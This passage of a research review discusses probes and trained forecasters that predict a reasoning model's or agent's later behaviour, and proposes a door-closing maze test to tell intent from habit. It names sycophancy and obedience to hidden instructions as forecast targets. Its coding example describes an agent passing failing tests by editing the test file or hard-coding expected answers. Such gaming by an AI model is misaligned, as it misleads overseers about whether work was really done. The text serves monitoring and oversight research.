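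*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) fixed the threshold, the analysis plan and the criterion for success before collecting any test episodes from gpt-oss-20b. This matters because choosing the threshold on the test data would make a probe look better than it is. The probes score an agent's message before the agent starts writing it or while the agent is still reasoning privately. The paper compares them, on the same messages, with a language model that reads the transcript. This is a good design for a short-range warning, but a long-horizon warning would have to come many steps earlier.

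### Two studies that forecast behaviour

Two studies from 2026 forecast what a reasoning model will do later. Neither predicts a whole trajectory.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested four open models on six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obedience to instructions hidden in data. They sampled ten responses per prompt and cut each response off after every sentence. From each cut they sampled ten new continuations and used the share that showed the behaviour as the label. They trained linear probes to predict this share from a middle-layer activation at the end of the sentence. Each behaviour had 100 training prompts and 100 test prompts.

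The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. Some of these accuracies partly reflect how rare the behaviour was. For example, only 7.7% of gpt-oss-20b's ordinary answers were wealth-seeking, so always predicting "no" would probably be right about 90% of the time. The errors in the predicted probabilities are better evidence, because they were clearly smaller than a constant guess's in every setting. They were typically 0.1 to 0.2 for free-form behaviours and 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice ones. Even a perfect probe would miss the labels by 0.12 on average when the true probability is one half, because each label comes from only ten continuations.

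Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour has already happened, were much worse at forecasting from earlier sentences. A warning system's probe should therefore be trained on activations from before the event. Kortukov and colleagues also used similar, nonlinear probes to choose among candidate sentences while a model was writing. In one model, this cut short-sighted choices from 46% to 5%, or raised them to 89% when the aim was reversed.

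They suggest that the probes capture the model's intentions, but they give no text-only baseline, and a partial chain of reasoning may already state or strongly suggest the decision. The steering results confirm that the forecasts are useful. They do not show that the model was already pursuing the outcome, because choosing between sentences also changes the text that the model reads next.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) retrain a copy of the target model to forecast the target's behavior, so the forecaster is not a probe on a fixed network. It sees the prompt, reasoning and answer from a single run. In one task it predicts how often the target would give the same answer again, and in the other, how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer. The labels come from ten runs of each original and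 altered prompt.

They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training. The scores are rank correlations with the labels:

| Target model and task | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, same answer again | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-3-7B, part removed | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, same answer again | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
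| Qwen3.5-2B, part removed | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Training only a small model on top of OLMo's fixed network, which is closer to using a probe, gave correlations of 0.48 for repeated answers and 0.25 for removed parts. The correlation for repeated answers is still higher than both readers', but the one for removed parts is far lower than theirs. Simple probes may therefore miss much of the information in a run.

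Leaving out the reasoning lowered the correlation for repeated answers from 0.57 to 0.32. For removed parts it fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the forecaster did almost as well with the prompt and answer alone, although Levy and colleagues say that the omission hurts both tasks substantially. The forecasts also transferred poorly to kinds of problem not seen in training, where the correlations for repeated answers were 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12. Retraining on the new problems improved all three.

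### Blocking the route

An agent that intends an outcome should look for another way to reach it when the usual route is blocked. A probe can forecast an agent's path accurately even if the agent has no such intent, because a habit of turning left is just as predictable as a wish to reach something on the left. The test below uses the causal evidence for a plan from the last section, and also changes an obstacle to see whether the agent looks for another route.

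Suppose a parcel lies at the end of the left-hand corridor, and a longer detour through the right-hand corridor also leads to it.

1. In open mazes, train a probe to forecast the agent's distance from the parcel over time. Then fix the probe and the threshold that separates high from low forecasts of reaching the parcel.
2. In new mazes, record the activation at second 1 and make the forecast.
3. At second 3, close a door in the left-hand corridor in a random half of the episodes. The random choice comes after the activation, so the activation cannot contain information about it.
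4. Give the agent enough time for the detour, and record whether it reaches the parcel.
5. Among the episodes with a closed door, compare agents with high and low forecasts.

The comparison separates three explanations:

| What drives the agent | High forecast, door closed | Low forecast, door closed |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of turning left | Few reach the parcel | Few reach the parcel |
| Attraction to any parcel nearby | Many take the detour | Many take the detour |
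| An intent already present at second 1 | Many take the detour | Few take the detour |

If 80% of the agents with high forecasts and 30% of those with low forecasts reach the parcel, 50 episodes of each kind are enough to detect the difference, which is 50 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. Detecting a difference between 55% and 45% would take about 400 episodes of each kind.

The test needs further controls. The two groups should face the same mazes, or the high forecasts may come from mazes with easier detours. In some episodes the researcher should visibly remove the parcel when the door closes, because an agent that wants the parcel then has no reason to take the detour. The obstacles should differ from those in training, so that the agent can't rely on a memorized second route. The researcher should also explicitly tell a separate group of agents to fetch the parcel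 despite the closed door. If they fail too, the detour is too hard and the test provides no evidence about intent.

The same design works for a coding agent. Suppose a probe forecasts that the agent will make a failing test pass by editing the test file. After recording the activation, the researcher makes that file read-only. An agent that intends to get a pass without fixing the program may write the expected answers into the code, while one that edits test files out of habit may go back to fixing the program. If the probe's forecasts from before the file was locked predict which agents look for another shortcut, those forecasts are evidence of intent and not just of habit.
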